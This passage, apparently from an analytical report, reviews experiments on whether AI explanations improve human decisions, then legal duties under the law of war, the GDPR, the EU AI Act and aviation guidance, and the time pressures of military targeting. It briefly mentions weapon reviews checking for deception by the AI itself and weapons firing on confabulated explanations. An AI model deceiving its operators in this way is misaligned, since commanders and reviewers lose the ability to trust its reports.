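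In a smaller study with a good model, saliency heatmaps again added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI system's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had the heatmaps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

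The two studies of fraudulent card payments show how much can depend on the design of an experiment. An online retailer's software scored each payment for risk, and human analysts reviewed the doubtful ones. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional analysts judged payments first from the payment details alone, then with the risk score, then with the score and an explanation. The explanations listed the six features that contributed most to the score, according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter (a method for models made of decision trees).

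*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and explanation methods but made it more like the real job. The share of fraudulent payments fell from half to 15%, matching the retailer's own review queue. Analysts could also pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, and the researchers measured lost revenue as well as accuracy. They added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

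| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study | Revenue lost, second study | Seconds per payment, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
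| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the first study, accuracy was 6 to 9 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but Jesus and colleagues found that none of these differences was statistically significant. Citing the two studies as opposite results on explanations, as people often do, therefore overstates the first. The studies differ more clearly on the effect of the score, which significantly lowered accuracy in the first and significantly raised it in the second.

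The share of fraudulent payments may explain much of this. An analyst who approved everything would be right half the time in the first study and 85% of the time in the second, which is better than any row of the table. The analysts were used to mostly honest customers, and in the first study they caught only between a quarter and just over a third of the frauds. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well they do this job. Under the costs that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, blocking an honest $100 payment loses the retailer $80, mostly because the customer may not try again, while approving a fraudulent one loses $300. None of the explanations led to significantly different revenue from the score alone.

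The explanations made analysts slower and more confident. Analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and of 27% to 36% with the real explanations. They were less confident with the fake explanations than with the real ones, so they could evidently tell that something was wrong, but their decisions were about as good.

Neither study is strong evidence about fraud analysts in general, because only three took part and they worked through the stages in a fixed order. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts got better at ignoring explanations as the experiment went on. But a method meant to work across operating conditions should still help when the proportion of frauds changes, and we can't tell from these studies whether it did.

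### Mazes and the cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that explanations often fail because checking them is too much work. If checking the explanation of an answer about a passage takes as long as reading the passage and answering the question, people have little reason to check. They predicted that explanations would reduce over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

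In five experiments, 731 people worked on mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI system named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted, and the path went through a wall whenever the exit was wrong.

- On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance.
- On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and increased accuracy.
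- Written directions ("left, left, up, right") were no better than the name of the exit alone, although they described the same path.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

A simplified version of the reasoning fits in one line. If a right answer is worth *b* to the user, checking costs effort worth *c*, and a check always finds the right answer, then checking is worthwhile when *b* − *c* is more than *qb*, or

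$$c < (1-q)\,b$$

When a system is right 80% of the time, a 50-cent bonus justifies up to 10 cents' worth of effort per maze, and a 1-cent bonus justifies up to 0.2 cents' worth. By the same formula, if developers improve a classifier from 80% to 99% accuracy, the effort worth spending on a check falls to a twentieth, so users are more likely to miss the remaining mistakes.

This account would explain the clinicians' results, since a heatmap over the bones doesn't make pneumonia easier to diagnose. The maze path is different because it proves the answer. Anyone who can follow it to the exit without crossing a wall knows that the exit is right, however the software found it. Even a perfectly faithful account of why a classifier labeled a vehicle a truck may not show whether the label is correct. An enlarged picture of the wheels, with the axles numbered, would be closer to the maze path.

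The mazes were also unusually favourable. Every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, whereas real explanations can make a wrong answer look reasonable.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write an explanation for nearly any task, so they offer the most direct test of whether one form of explanation helps across tasks. Cohen and colleagues tested written explanations on the visual puzzles again, with 100 new participants, and on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with 80 participants. Each group had 20 people, and each person answered ten questions. The researchers chose questions on which the AI system was right 60% of the time.

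| Task and support | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, with model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, with model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, with expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

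On the puzzles, people with no help were right 24.6% of the time. Every kind of AI support greatly improved accuracy, but none was significantly better than the AI's answer alone. On the LSAT questions, the model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points and helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. People who saw these explanations were the only group in the LSAT experiment to beat the AI system's own accuracy of 60%.

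The cost of checking may again be the reason. A reader can compare a written argument with the written question and see where a step doesn't follow. To check a written account of a visual pattern, the reader has to match phrases to shapes, much like following directions through a maze. Cohen and colleagues didn't measure this, however, and the task wasn't the only thing that changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles, and ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the LSAT questions, so some of the difference could be due to the better model. The LSAT experiment also had no group working alone. (It reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting wrong answers, which is probably a copying error in one of them.)

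The trust ratings would not have shown which explanations worked. Participants rated their trust in the model's explanations at 3.95 out of 5 on the puzzles and 4.45 on the LSAT questions, both fairly high, but they corrected three times as many wrong answers on the LSAT questions. Even there, they missed more than half of the wrong answers.

Better-written explanations can worsen decisions if the writing only makes an answer more persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with neutral explanations and with explanations written to be more or less persuasive. With predictions alone, 24 of 80 participants were more accurate than the AI system. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations and lower with both the more and the less persuasive ones, though this analysis was exploratory.

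Giving people something to check seems to work better than giving them an explanation. In an experiment in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources encouraged people to accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones. An intelligence analyst comparing two informants might likewise gain more from links to the sentences where their reports conflict than from a fluent paragraph about which informant is more reliable.

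### What the studies show together

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles in which people chose among fixed options. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given AI advice without explanations (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller.

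Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals (changes to the input that would have changed the output). So none of these forms is a safe choice for every task. They may still differ on a given task, because a form that helps on one task and harms on another can have an average effect near zero.

Some of the gains may also have little to do with understanding. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive texts and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. But people are often very bad at this task, and in an experiment with hotel reviews they were right 51.1% of the time on their own, barely better than guessing. When an AI system is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their score. Vasconcelos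 and colleagues raise this problem with earlier studies, and they kept their simulated system about as accurate as the participants to avoid it.

Human and AI judgments can also be combined without showing people the AI system's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) had the person and the system judge each case independently, with a tiebreak when they disagreed. It compared this method with explained AI advice in 16 experimental conditions, with 1,423 people in total, and the method was more accurate in 11. It did worse on the hotel reviews, where human tiebreakers were little better than chance. The method works with any classifier, and for an army with competent analysts, it might be a better use of their time than reading explanations.

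### Expertise, time pressure and military tasks

Experts might use explanations better than the online volunteers in most experiments, because they can compare them with their own knowledge. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) found that heatmaps improved domain experts' performance in two preregistered experiments. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites work by Wang and Yin on predicting reoffending, in which lists of feature contributions met more of the goals of an explanation when users knew something about the subject. But the clinicians, neurosurgeons and fraud analysts were experts too, so expertise isn't enough by itself.

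Experience with a particular system might matter more, but few researchers have studied it. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI systems. The typical study had one session, no practice, about 30 decisions and no feedback on whether those decisions were right. Only ten studies included feedback, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI system changed over time. The experiments therefore show how people use explanations when they first use a system, whereas Wood's handlers would spend months with one.

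Explanations take time to read, which matters more when people must decide quickly. With real explanations, the fraud analysts took between 6 and 16 seconds longer per payment than with the score alone. These averages seem to include an allowance for payments the analysts passed to a senior colleague. Such a delay is a nuisance in a shop's back office, but it could be decisive when a ship's crew has a minute to identify an aircraft.

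In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose that software for emergency and military teams should estimate the user's stress and workload from brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements, and shorten its explanations when the user is overloaded. They cite a finding by Paleja and colleagues that adjusting the level of detail helps novices under load but may frustrate experts. They haven't tested whether their proposed design improves decisions.

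The most relevant positive result for the military comes from a project funded by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. According to the University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions*, researchers based explanations for military commanders on theories of how people understand complex situations. In a series of experiments, an AI planning agent helped people allocate resources. They performed better and trusted the agent more with these explanations than with an existing baseline that had none.

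Resource allocation is a promising task for explanations because a user can often check part of a plan, such as whether a unit has been sent to two places at once. But the university's summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvement. It also doesn't say how often the agent was wrong, so higher trust could be good or bad. The results were encouraging enough for the funders to start a three-year project on maritime intelligence, where analysts usually have less opportunity to check the answer.

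### Whether a benefit carries over

No experiment seems to have found that the same kind of explanation, without redesign, helped people on two different tasks. The closest comparison is by Cohen and colleagues, in which explanations helped on only one of the two tasks.

An explanation that helps people with one task may not help them with another, even when the system is the same. Researchers often test explanations by asking people to predict the model's output, because this is easier to set up than a real decision. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at such predictions did not show whether the explanations would help with the actual task. Similarly, the radiologists in DARPA's programme were better at predicting the software's output than at predicting the illness.

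Explanations may help on any task where they make an answer much easier to check. This fits the results for the mazes, the clinicians and the clickable sources, and it could explain the LSAT result. But only the maze experiments deliberately varied how much effort checking took.

An experiment on carry-over could start with the truck classifier. The researchers would

1. fix the explanation method and its display before choosing the later tasks,
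2. randomly assign analysts to work alone, with the AI system's answer, with the answer and its explanation, or with the answer and an explanation taken from a different case,
3. let everyone practise on truck photographs, with feedback, until they stop improving,
4. move them to new tasks, such as counting vehicles in a convoy and comparing informants' reports, and
5. use the system's natural mistakes at their natural rate, and weigh each kind of error by what it would cost in the field.

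If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 76% on trucks and from 70% to 75% on informants' reports, that would be evidence that the benefit carries over. If accuracy on the reports stayed at 70%, the method would be useful only for trucks. The researchers should also measure how often analysts accept wrong answers on each task, for the reason given in the snowfall example.

Such an experiment would need about 1,250 decisions per group on each task to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 70% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level, even if all decisions were independent. The groups in Cohen and colleagues' experiments made only 200. Over-reliance is even harder to measure because only the AI system's wrong answers count. Detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40% takes about 385 wrong answers per group, or more than 1,900 decisions if the system is wrong a fifth of the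 time.

The same experiment could test Wood's warning about analysts who carry old habits to a new system. After the practice stage, the researchers would replace the truck classifier with one that makes different mistakes but whose explanations appear on the same display. They would compare the practised analysts with analysts who had never seen the old classifier. If the practised analysts accepted more of the new classifier's wrong labels than the others did, the shared display would be doing harm.

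## Whether one explanation can satisfy different legal duties

The law may require an explanation even if it improves nobody's decision. Lenders and armies have legal duties that are hard to meet if nobody knows why a system produced its output, and aviation regulators are writing similar rules. But these duties have different purposes. A customer who is refused credit has to be able to contest the decision, an accident investigator has to prevent future crashes, and a commander has to decide whether an attack is lawful.

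### What a commander must know before an attack

The treaties on the law of war don't mention AI. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Sullivan derives the need for explanations from three rules that commanders already have to follow.

The rule of distinction requires combatants to tell military targets from civilians. Sullivan thinks AI is most promising here, since software can search huge amounts of data for patterns and may recognise targets more accurately than people do. Distinction is harder with civilians who may be taking a direct part in the fighting, such as the driver of an unmarked truck that may be carrying ammunition to a gun position. According to a US naval handbook that Sullivan quotes, international law doesn't define direct participation, so combatants must make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available. A commander who sees only the label "hostile"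 has no facts to judge, and would need to know what the driver did, when, and what the evidence is.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software may estimate the harm well, but the advantage depends on plans that can change within hours. Destroying a supply truck gives a greater advantage just before an offensive than after a ceasefire. Germany holds that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. If software combines harm and advantage into a single recommendation, the commander needs to see each one separately, including the value the software assigned to the advantage. Otherwise, as Sullivan warns, commanders may lose control of the judgment without knowing it. Explaining the classifier's truck label wouldn't help, because the classifier estimates neither harm nor advantage.

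The rules on precautions require commanders to verify that a target is a military objective, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to take "constant care" to spare civilians. To follow these rules, a commander would need to know what information led to the system's recommendation, how the system weighed it, and whether anything has changed since.

Little of this concerns the inside of a neural network. The army could display the age of a photograph, its source and a separate estimate of civilian harm without any explanation method. A commander can also verify a target independently. If a second drone shows soldiers loading shells onto the truck, it hardly matters why the classifier called it military. Sullivan's argument is strongest when there is no independent evidence, such as when software marks a person as a target because of a pattern of phone contacts. A commander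 who doesn't know what the pattern was can't judge whether it means anything.

In *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Salmanowitz (2018) was encouraged by DARPA's programme and expected operators to learn from explanations in simulated missions which cues a weapon relied on. Whoever decided to delegate a task to the weapon could then be held responsible for a later mistake. Designers might even program a weapon to attack only if its own explanation met certain criteria. This would be dangerous with present methods, because the weapon could fire based on a confabulated explanation that happened to meet the criteria.

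### Whether test results can replace an explanation

States are supposed to settle some of these questions before a weapon reaches a commander. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. (The organisation Article 36 takes its name from this rule.) The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

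In June 2026, the Lieber Institute published ten questions about AI in warfare by William Boothby, a retired deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services. One is whether good test results are enough when nobody knows how a system turns inputs into outputs. The system might have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same logic could later produce a disaster.

Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set thresholds that depend on what a system does and how bad a failure would be. He thinks most uses of force would need a high or very high score on a scale from 0 to 10, and a decision to use a nuclear weapon might need a 10.

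Testing alone can't establish absolute confidence (a 10). The truck classifier made no errors on 3,000 test photographs, which supported an upper limit of about 0.1% on its error rate. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take about three million test results without an error. Explanations can't close that gap, since even the best explainers produce many false claims. If a decision requires absolute confidence, the better conclusion is that nobody should base it on a system like this.

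Boothby points out that a rule against all unexplained AI, by contrast, could prohibit capabilities that already exist, and that a state fighting for survival will probably use whatever gives it an advantage. The second point is a prediction about states, not an argument about what the law permits. His comparison with human error is more useful. When people make mistakes, others can usually find out what went wrong and learn from it, whereas the cause of an AI system's mistake may take too long to find or never be found. That is a reason to want explanations after a failure, even if tests were enough to approve the weapon.

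Boothby wants testers to reproduce the tasks the system will perform and the kinds, sources and quantities of data it will receive. Boothby also wants them to check whether the system reliably warns its operator when something is wrong because of bias, hacking, a misunderstood task or deception by the AI itself. They should also try to measure how opaque the system is.

Two parts of this proposal are doubtful. Boothby says testers must have a complete list of possible causes of failure, but UNIDIR's warning about failures that nobody can anticipate implies that no such list exists. Opacity also has no agreed unit. A review could instead report three things that testers can count:

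- the error rate in each condition in which the army intends to use the system,
- the share of its errors about which the system warned the operator, and
- how much better testers predict the effects of changed inputs when they have its explanations.

A weapon review covers only the circumstances in which the armed forces intend to use the weapon, and a change in those circumstances requires new legal advice. This is hard to apply to a general language model, whose users choose the task with each prompt. Boothby also asks whether anyone could explain the combined output of several linked AI systems, even if each could be explained separately.

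Boothby and Sullivan seem to disagree about how much a commander has to understand. Boothby thinks commanders may assume that a weapon issued to them is lawful if they keep to the limits set out in its documents. But a review can establish only that the classifier is acceptable for finding trucks in certain conditions, not that the vehicle now on the screen is a military objective, and the duties Sullivan describes apply to every attack.

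### NATO and US policy

NATO's first AI strategy included "Explainability and Traceability" among its principles and required military AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Its revised strategy kept the principles but set no goals for explainability, according to Sullivan. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and several other countries adopted in November 2023, doesn't mention explainability. It isn't legally binding and commits states only to "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

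Sullivan objects that this covers how developers built a model but not the model itself. Such documents would help a weapon reviewer, but they would help a commander little in assessing a particular recommendation. He suspects that governments lost interest in explainability because generative AI was advancing quickly and because they believed that more accurate models are harder to explain, a belief Rudin disputes.

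Sullivan wrote in August 2024, and either government body may have changed its position since. In June 2026, Boothby still said that states might need to set thresholds for trustworthiness.

### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the most detailed ruling on what a civilian explanation must contain. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that the customer wasn't creditworthy.

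The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision based solely on automated processing significantly affects them. In a case before a Viennese court, a credit agency had told a customer that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment that had led to her being turned down. An expert appointed by the court thought the agency should disclose the formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought it should provide a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

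The Court of Justice instead held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, and a model's complexity doesn't excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court based this on the right to contest automated decisions, which people can't use properly without knowing the reasons. The same explanation therefore has to be faithful, short and useful for an objection.

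The Court suggested that one way to do this is to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP scores can't reliably show this, but the agency can find out by changing the data and running the model again.

But the Court didn't specify which changes a company must report. Suppose a lender approves loans at a score of 0.50 and gives an applicant 0.42. Paying off a car loan would have raised the score to 0.55, and living in another district would have raised it to 0.53. The first fact tells the applicant how to get a loan, while the second might be grounds for a complaint. Both are true, but the lender could mention only the car loan.

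Companies also can't use trade secrets as a blanket reason to refuse explanations. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A judge may therefore be able to check an explanation against the real calculation even when the customer can't.

### The AI Act and its new dates

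The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) divides legal duties between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for those organisations to interpret the output. The systems must also log events automatically and allow human oversight. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so these duties don't cover the army's truck classifier.

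*Article 86* of the European Union's AI Act gives people affected by a decision a separate right to obtain from the organisation that made it "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it applies even if the decision wasn't based solely on automated processing. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A bank might satisfy much of this duty by describing how its loan officer used the score, without explaining how the network calculated it.

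The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the developers' duties.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Transparency, logging and oversight for listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Right to an explanation under Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |

The date for Article 86 hasn't changed because the amendment doesn't mention it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that duties the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a borrower who relied on Article 86 today might hear that no system is high-risk yet.

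Under the amended Act, operators of high-risk systems already in use when the new rules begin must comply only if the design later changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A private bank that kept its old model might therefore never have to give an explanation under Article 86. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

### Explanations for the cockpit and for the investigation

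Aviation regulators have planned explanations for several audiences from the start. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* separates the explanations crews need while operating a system from those developers, certifiers and investigators need before or after it is in use.

The guidance isn't binding, but EASA is using it as the basis for new rules. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026 (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). The July amendments require EU lawmakers to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components.

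A flight crew needs a special explanation when software recommends an airport for a diversion, but not when it only improves a display, for instance by marking nearby aircraft. When an explanation is needed, its timing matters as much as its content. Software that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before doing so, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, the explanation may have to wait until the danger has passed. An experienced pilot may need less detail than a novice.

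EASA counts what a crew learns in training as "latent explainability", because pilots who know how a system works can often infer why it behaves as it does. This is close to Wood's idea of a handler, but EASA also wants explanations during flight.

Investigators need a recording. It should start automatically, no later than the AI system does, and preserve the system's inputs and outputs in order, along with the crew's interactions with it. On an aircraft, the recording must survive a crash and last for long periods without power. Airlines can use similar data to monitor safety, and manufacturers can use it to detect distribution shift. EASA allows one recording system to serve more than one of these purposes.

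The guidance also covers the reuse of approved models. If a model moves to a different airport, the developer can keep the earlier analysis of who needs explanations and why, but must reassess the methods that produce them. If the model gets a new function, such as detecting drones instead of aircraft, the developer must redo both. If only the computer hardware changes, the developer doesn't have to reconsider the choice of method. EASA therefore doesn't assume that an explanation method approved in one place will satisfy its objectives in another.

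The agency also doesn't rely heavily on explanations for safety. It gives examples of explanation methods, including saliency maps and local approximations (the family that includes LIME), but calls them illustrative. It will not initially accept machine learning in aircraft components at the two highest levels of criticality. It also expects that developers won't always be able to explain a model's inner workings, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

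### Four people and the same kind of model

Suppose a bank, an airline and an army each use a neural network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. The bank's network estimates a 0.42 chance that a borrower will repay, and the bank refuses the loan. The airline's network estimates a 0.42 chance that the runway is clear and recommends against landing. The pilot lands anyway and hits a snowplough, and an investigator examines the accident. The army's network outputs 0.90 for "military truck", and a targeting officer has to advise on an attack.

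| Person | Has to decide | Needs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower | Whether to object, or what to change | The data the bank used, and which changes would have reversed the refusal | In time to object |
| Pilot | Whether to land | "Vehicle on runway", and a warning if the conditions are unlike those tested | Within seconds |
| Investigator | How to prevent another accident | Everything the system received, produced and displayed, and what the crew did | Over the following months |
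| Targeting officer | Whether the attack would be lawful | The photograph and its age, evidence that the vehicle might be civilian, the classifier's usual mistakes, and a separate estimate of civilian harm | Before the attack |

One record format could support all four. Each record would contain the input, the output, the system's confidence, the time, the exact model version, whether the conditions were within the tested range, and what the user saw and did. If the organisation also keeps a working copy of that model version, it can rerun the case with changes to the input. The bank can enter lower debts for the borrower, the investigator can remove the snow from the image, and the army can remove the tarpaulin.

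The investigator, a regulator, a judge or a war crimes tribunal could work directly from this record, because they have time and can call on experts. A weapon reviewer could use the records from trials. The borrower would need an explanation drawn from the record, since the Court of Justice ruled out a description of every step. The pilot has no time to read the record. The targeting officer needs facts that no log of the classifier would contain, such as how much the truck matters to the enemy's plans.

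The borrower, the pilot and the officer therefore need different explanations, not longer or shorter versions of the same one. The borrower may contest how the bank reached its decision, so their explanation has to describe what the model did with their data. The pilot and the officer mainly need evidence about the runway and the vehicle. "Without the tarpaulin, the output falls to 0.40" is the kind of statement the Court suggested for credit decisions, but it doesn't show the officer that the truck is military.

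A common format wouldn't give everyone access to the records either. The bank's record may contain trade secrets, and the army's will probably be classified. Official air accident investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to establish who was responsible, whereas a tribunal may want the same kind of data to convict someone. The record would also lose much of its value if a supplier withdrew the model, because investigators could still read what the model had done but no longer test why.

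## Whether military operations leave room for explanations

A targeting officer who asks why software recommended a target may have days or only minutes to get an answer. Planners can study a barracks long before an attack because it stays in place, but a truck may drive away before anyone has read why the classifier labelled it military.

The largest recent use of such software was in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces planned their attacks with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the data company Palantir. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Maven as a program that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, can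 suggest targets, and helps staff decide how to attack them, down to the fuel and munitions required. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

### From sensor to strike

Militaries call the steps from finding a target to attacking it a kill chain. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional one that uses kinds of software it says advanced militaries already have. An army is watching a town across the border. Its software compares satellite images and flags unmarked trucks at a disused community centre, so the army starts tracking every phone that enters the site. One phone sends a message in a regional dialect, and the software's translation includes the words "launching soon". The system matches the phone to a man called Christo, and a risk model scores him 7 out of 10, just enough to count as an enemy fighter. An analyst has three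 minutes to review the evidence. A drone then films people loading trucks, and the analyst urgently recommends a strike before the convoy leaves.

Each step offers something different to explain.

| Step | Useful explanation | Mainly for | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | When and where each image or message came from | Intelligence analysts | Seconds, if the software stores it |
| Detection | What led to the label "truck", and whether conditions match the tests | Image analysts | Days for a building, minutes for a truck |
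| Fusion of intelligence | Which source supports each claim, and which sources conflict | Intelligence analysts | Days or minutes, as above |
| Ranking | Why this target comes before others | Targeting officers | Hours or days for a planned attack |
| Human review | Which evidence is independent of the recommendation | Reviewers and lawyers | A day or two for a planned attack, three minutes in the story |
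| Strike | What has changed since the review | Commanders | Seconds or minutes |
| Assessment | Why the system recommended what the weapon hit | Investigators and engineers | Weeks or months |

Ranking targets involves a judgment that no explanation of the model can cover. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the military could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may still divide a coalition or lose the cooperation of local people. If the software's ranking did not take those effects into account, an explanation of why it put a target first will not mention them.

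### How much time a reviewer has

US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or about one every 29 seconds.

But many reviewers can work at once, so these figures don't show how long a reviewer has for each target. Giving 1,000 targets a three-minute review like the one in the Airwars story would take 50 hours, which seven people could cover in one eight-hour shift. Half-hour reviews would take 500 hours, or 63 people working the same shift. That isn't many for a military that, by Albergotti's account, has thousands of people gathering intelligence and building target lists. Planners also choose fixed targets in advance, and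 reviewers normally look at them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

For fixed targets, then, the shortage of time is largely a matter of staffing and priorities. Zhang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that US Central Command, which runs the war, had its civilian-harm team cut from ten people to one. If the team had tried to review 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day, ten people could have spent almost five minutes on each target, while one person could have spent only 29 seconds.

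When targets are moving, the enemy determines how quickly people must decide. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that AI had compressed some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports her view that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and that their approval alone does not demonstrate control.

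Reading an explanation would take up 3% to 9% of a three-minute review if it caused the same delay as it did for the fraud analysts. Checking the explanation would take much longer. In the Airwars story, the software explains Christo's score by listing the evidence behind it, including his social media contacts, six phone calls to enemy soldiers and three trips near an enemy base. The analyst can't verify the translated posts in the time allowed, skips the rest of the evidence and confirms the score.

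### Secrecy, small computers and deception

Lack of time is one obstacle, and suppliers can be another. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who work on data science for the Dutch defence ministry, write that companies able to build advanced military AI often either don't make it explainable, or do so but keep their methods secret to protect their competitive advantage. They suggest contracts that keep the code closed to the market but open to trusted government auditors. This would help weapon reviewers and investigators, but it would do little for an analyst with three minutes, who couldn't use the code anyway.

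Lindelauf and Meerveld also report that explanations often get worse when the data changes, even in object detection, a fairly narrow task. An explanation's quality depends heavily on the model's design, its training data and where people use it, so a classifier's labels and explanations may become unreliable at the same time.

A drone that has lost contact with its base can use only its onboard computer. Gradient saliency would still be fast enough, but Bilodeau and colleagues' watermark test, which is more dependable, takes 20,000 runs. A computer that classifies 30 images a second would need 11 minutes to complete them. It makes more sense to run such tests before the mission and have the drone store its images for investigators. During the flight, a weak radio link may carry only a short warning, such as "conditions unlike those tested".

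Enemies can also alter what the sensors detect. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the same hearing that relatively small changes in the input can substantially change the output of statistical AI. A driver could fool the truck classifier by removing the tarpaulin, and a wooden decoy with the right wheels and a tarpaulin might score as high as a real truck. A faithful explanation would cite the wheels and tarpaulin in both cases, so it wouldn't reveal the decoy. A heat sensor that detected no warm engine would be more useful.

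Recommendations may also come from an ally's system. RUSI urges European allies to align their targeting systems and procedures, partly to avoid striking the same target twice. But it considers seamless links between every sensor, decision-maker and weapon more a vision than a reality. Suppose a Dutch officer receives "military truck, 0.90" from an American system that the officer has never trained on and may not have clearance to inspect. An explanation in a familiar format could create the false confidence that Wood fears. The photograph and a list of the system's usual mistakes would be more useful.

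### When one model feeds another

Christo's case depends on four linked outputs: the translation, the match between the phone and his name, the risk score, and the drone's identification of people loading trucks. Suppose the analyst gets an explanation of each, and each has a 90% chance of being faithful. If the chances are independent, all four are faithful with probability

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

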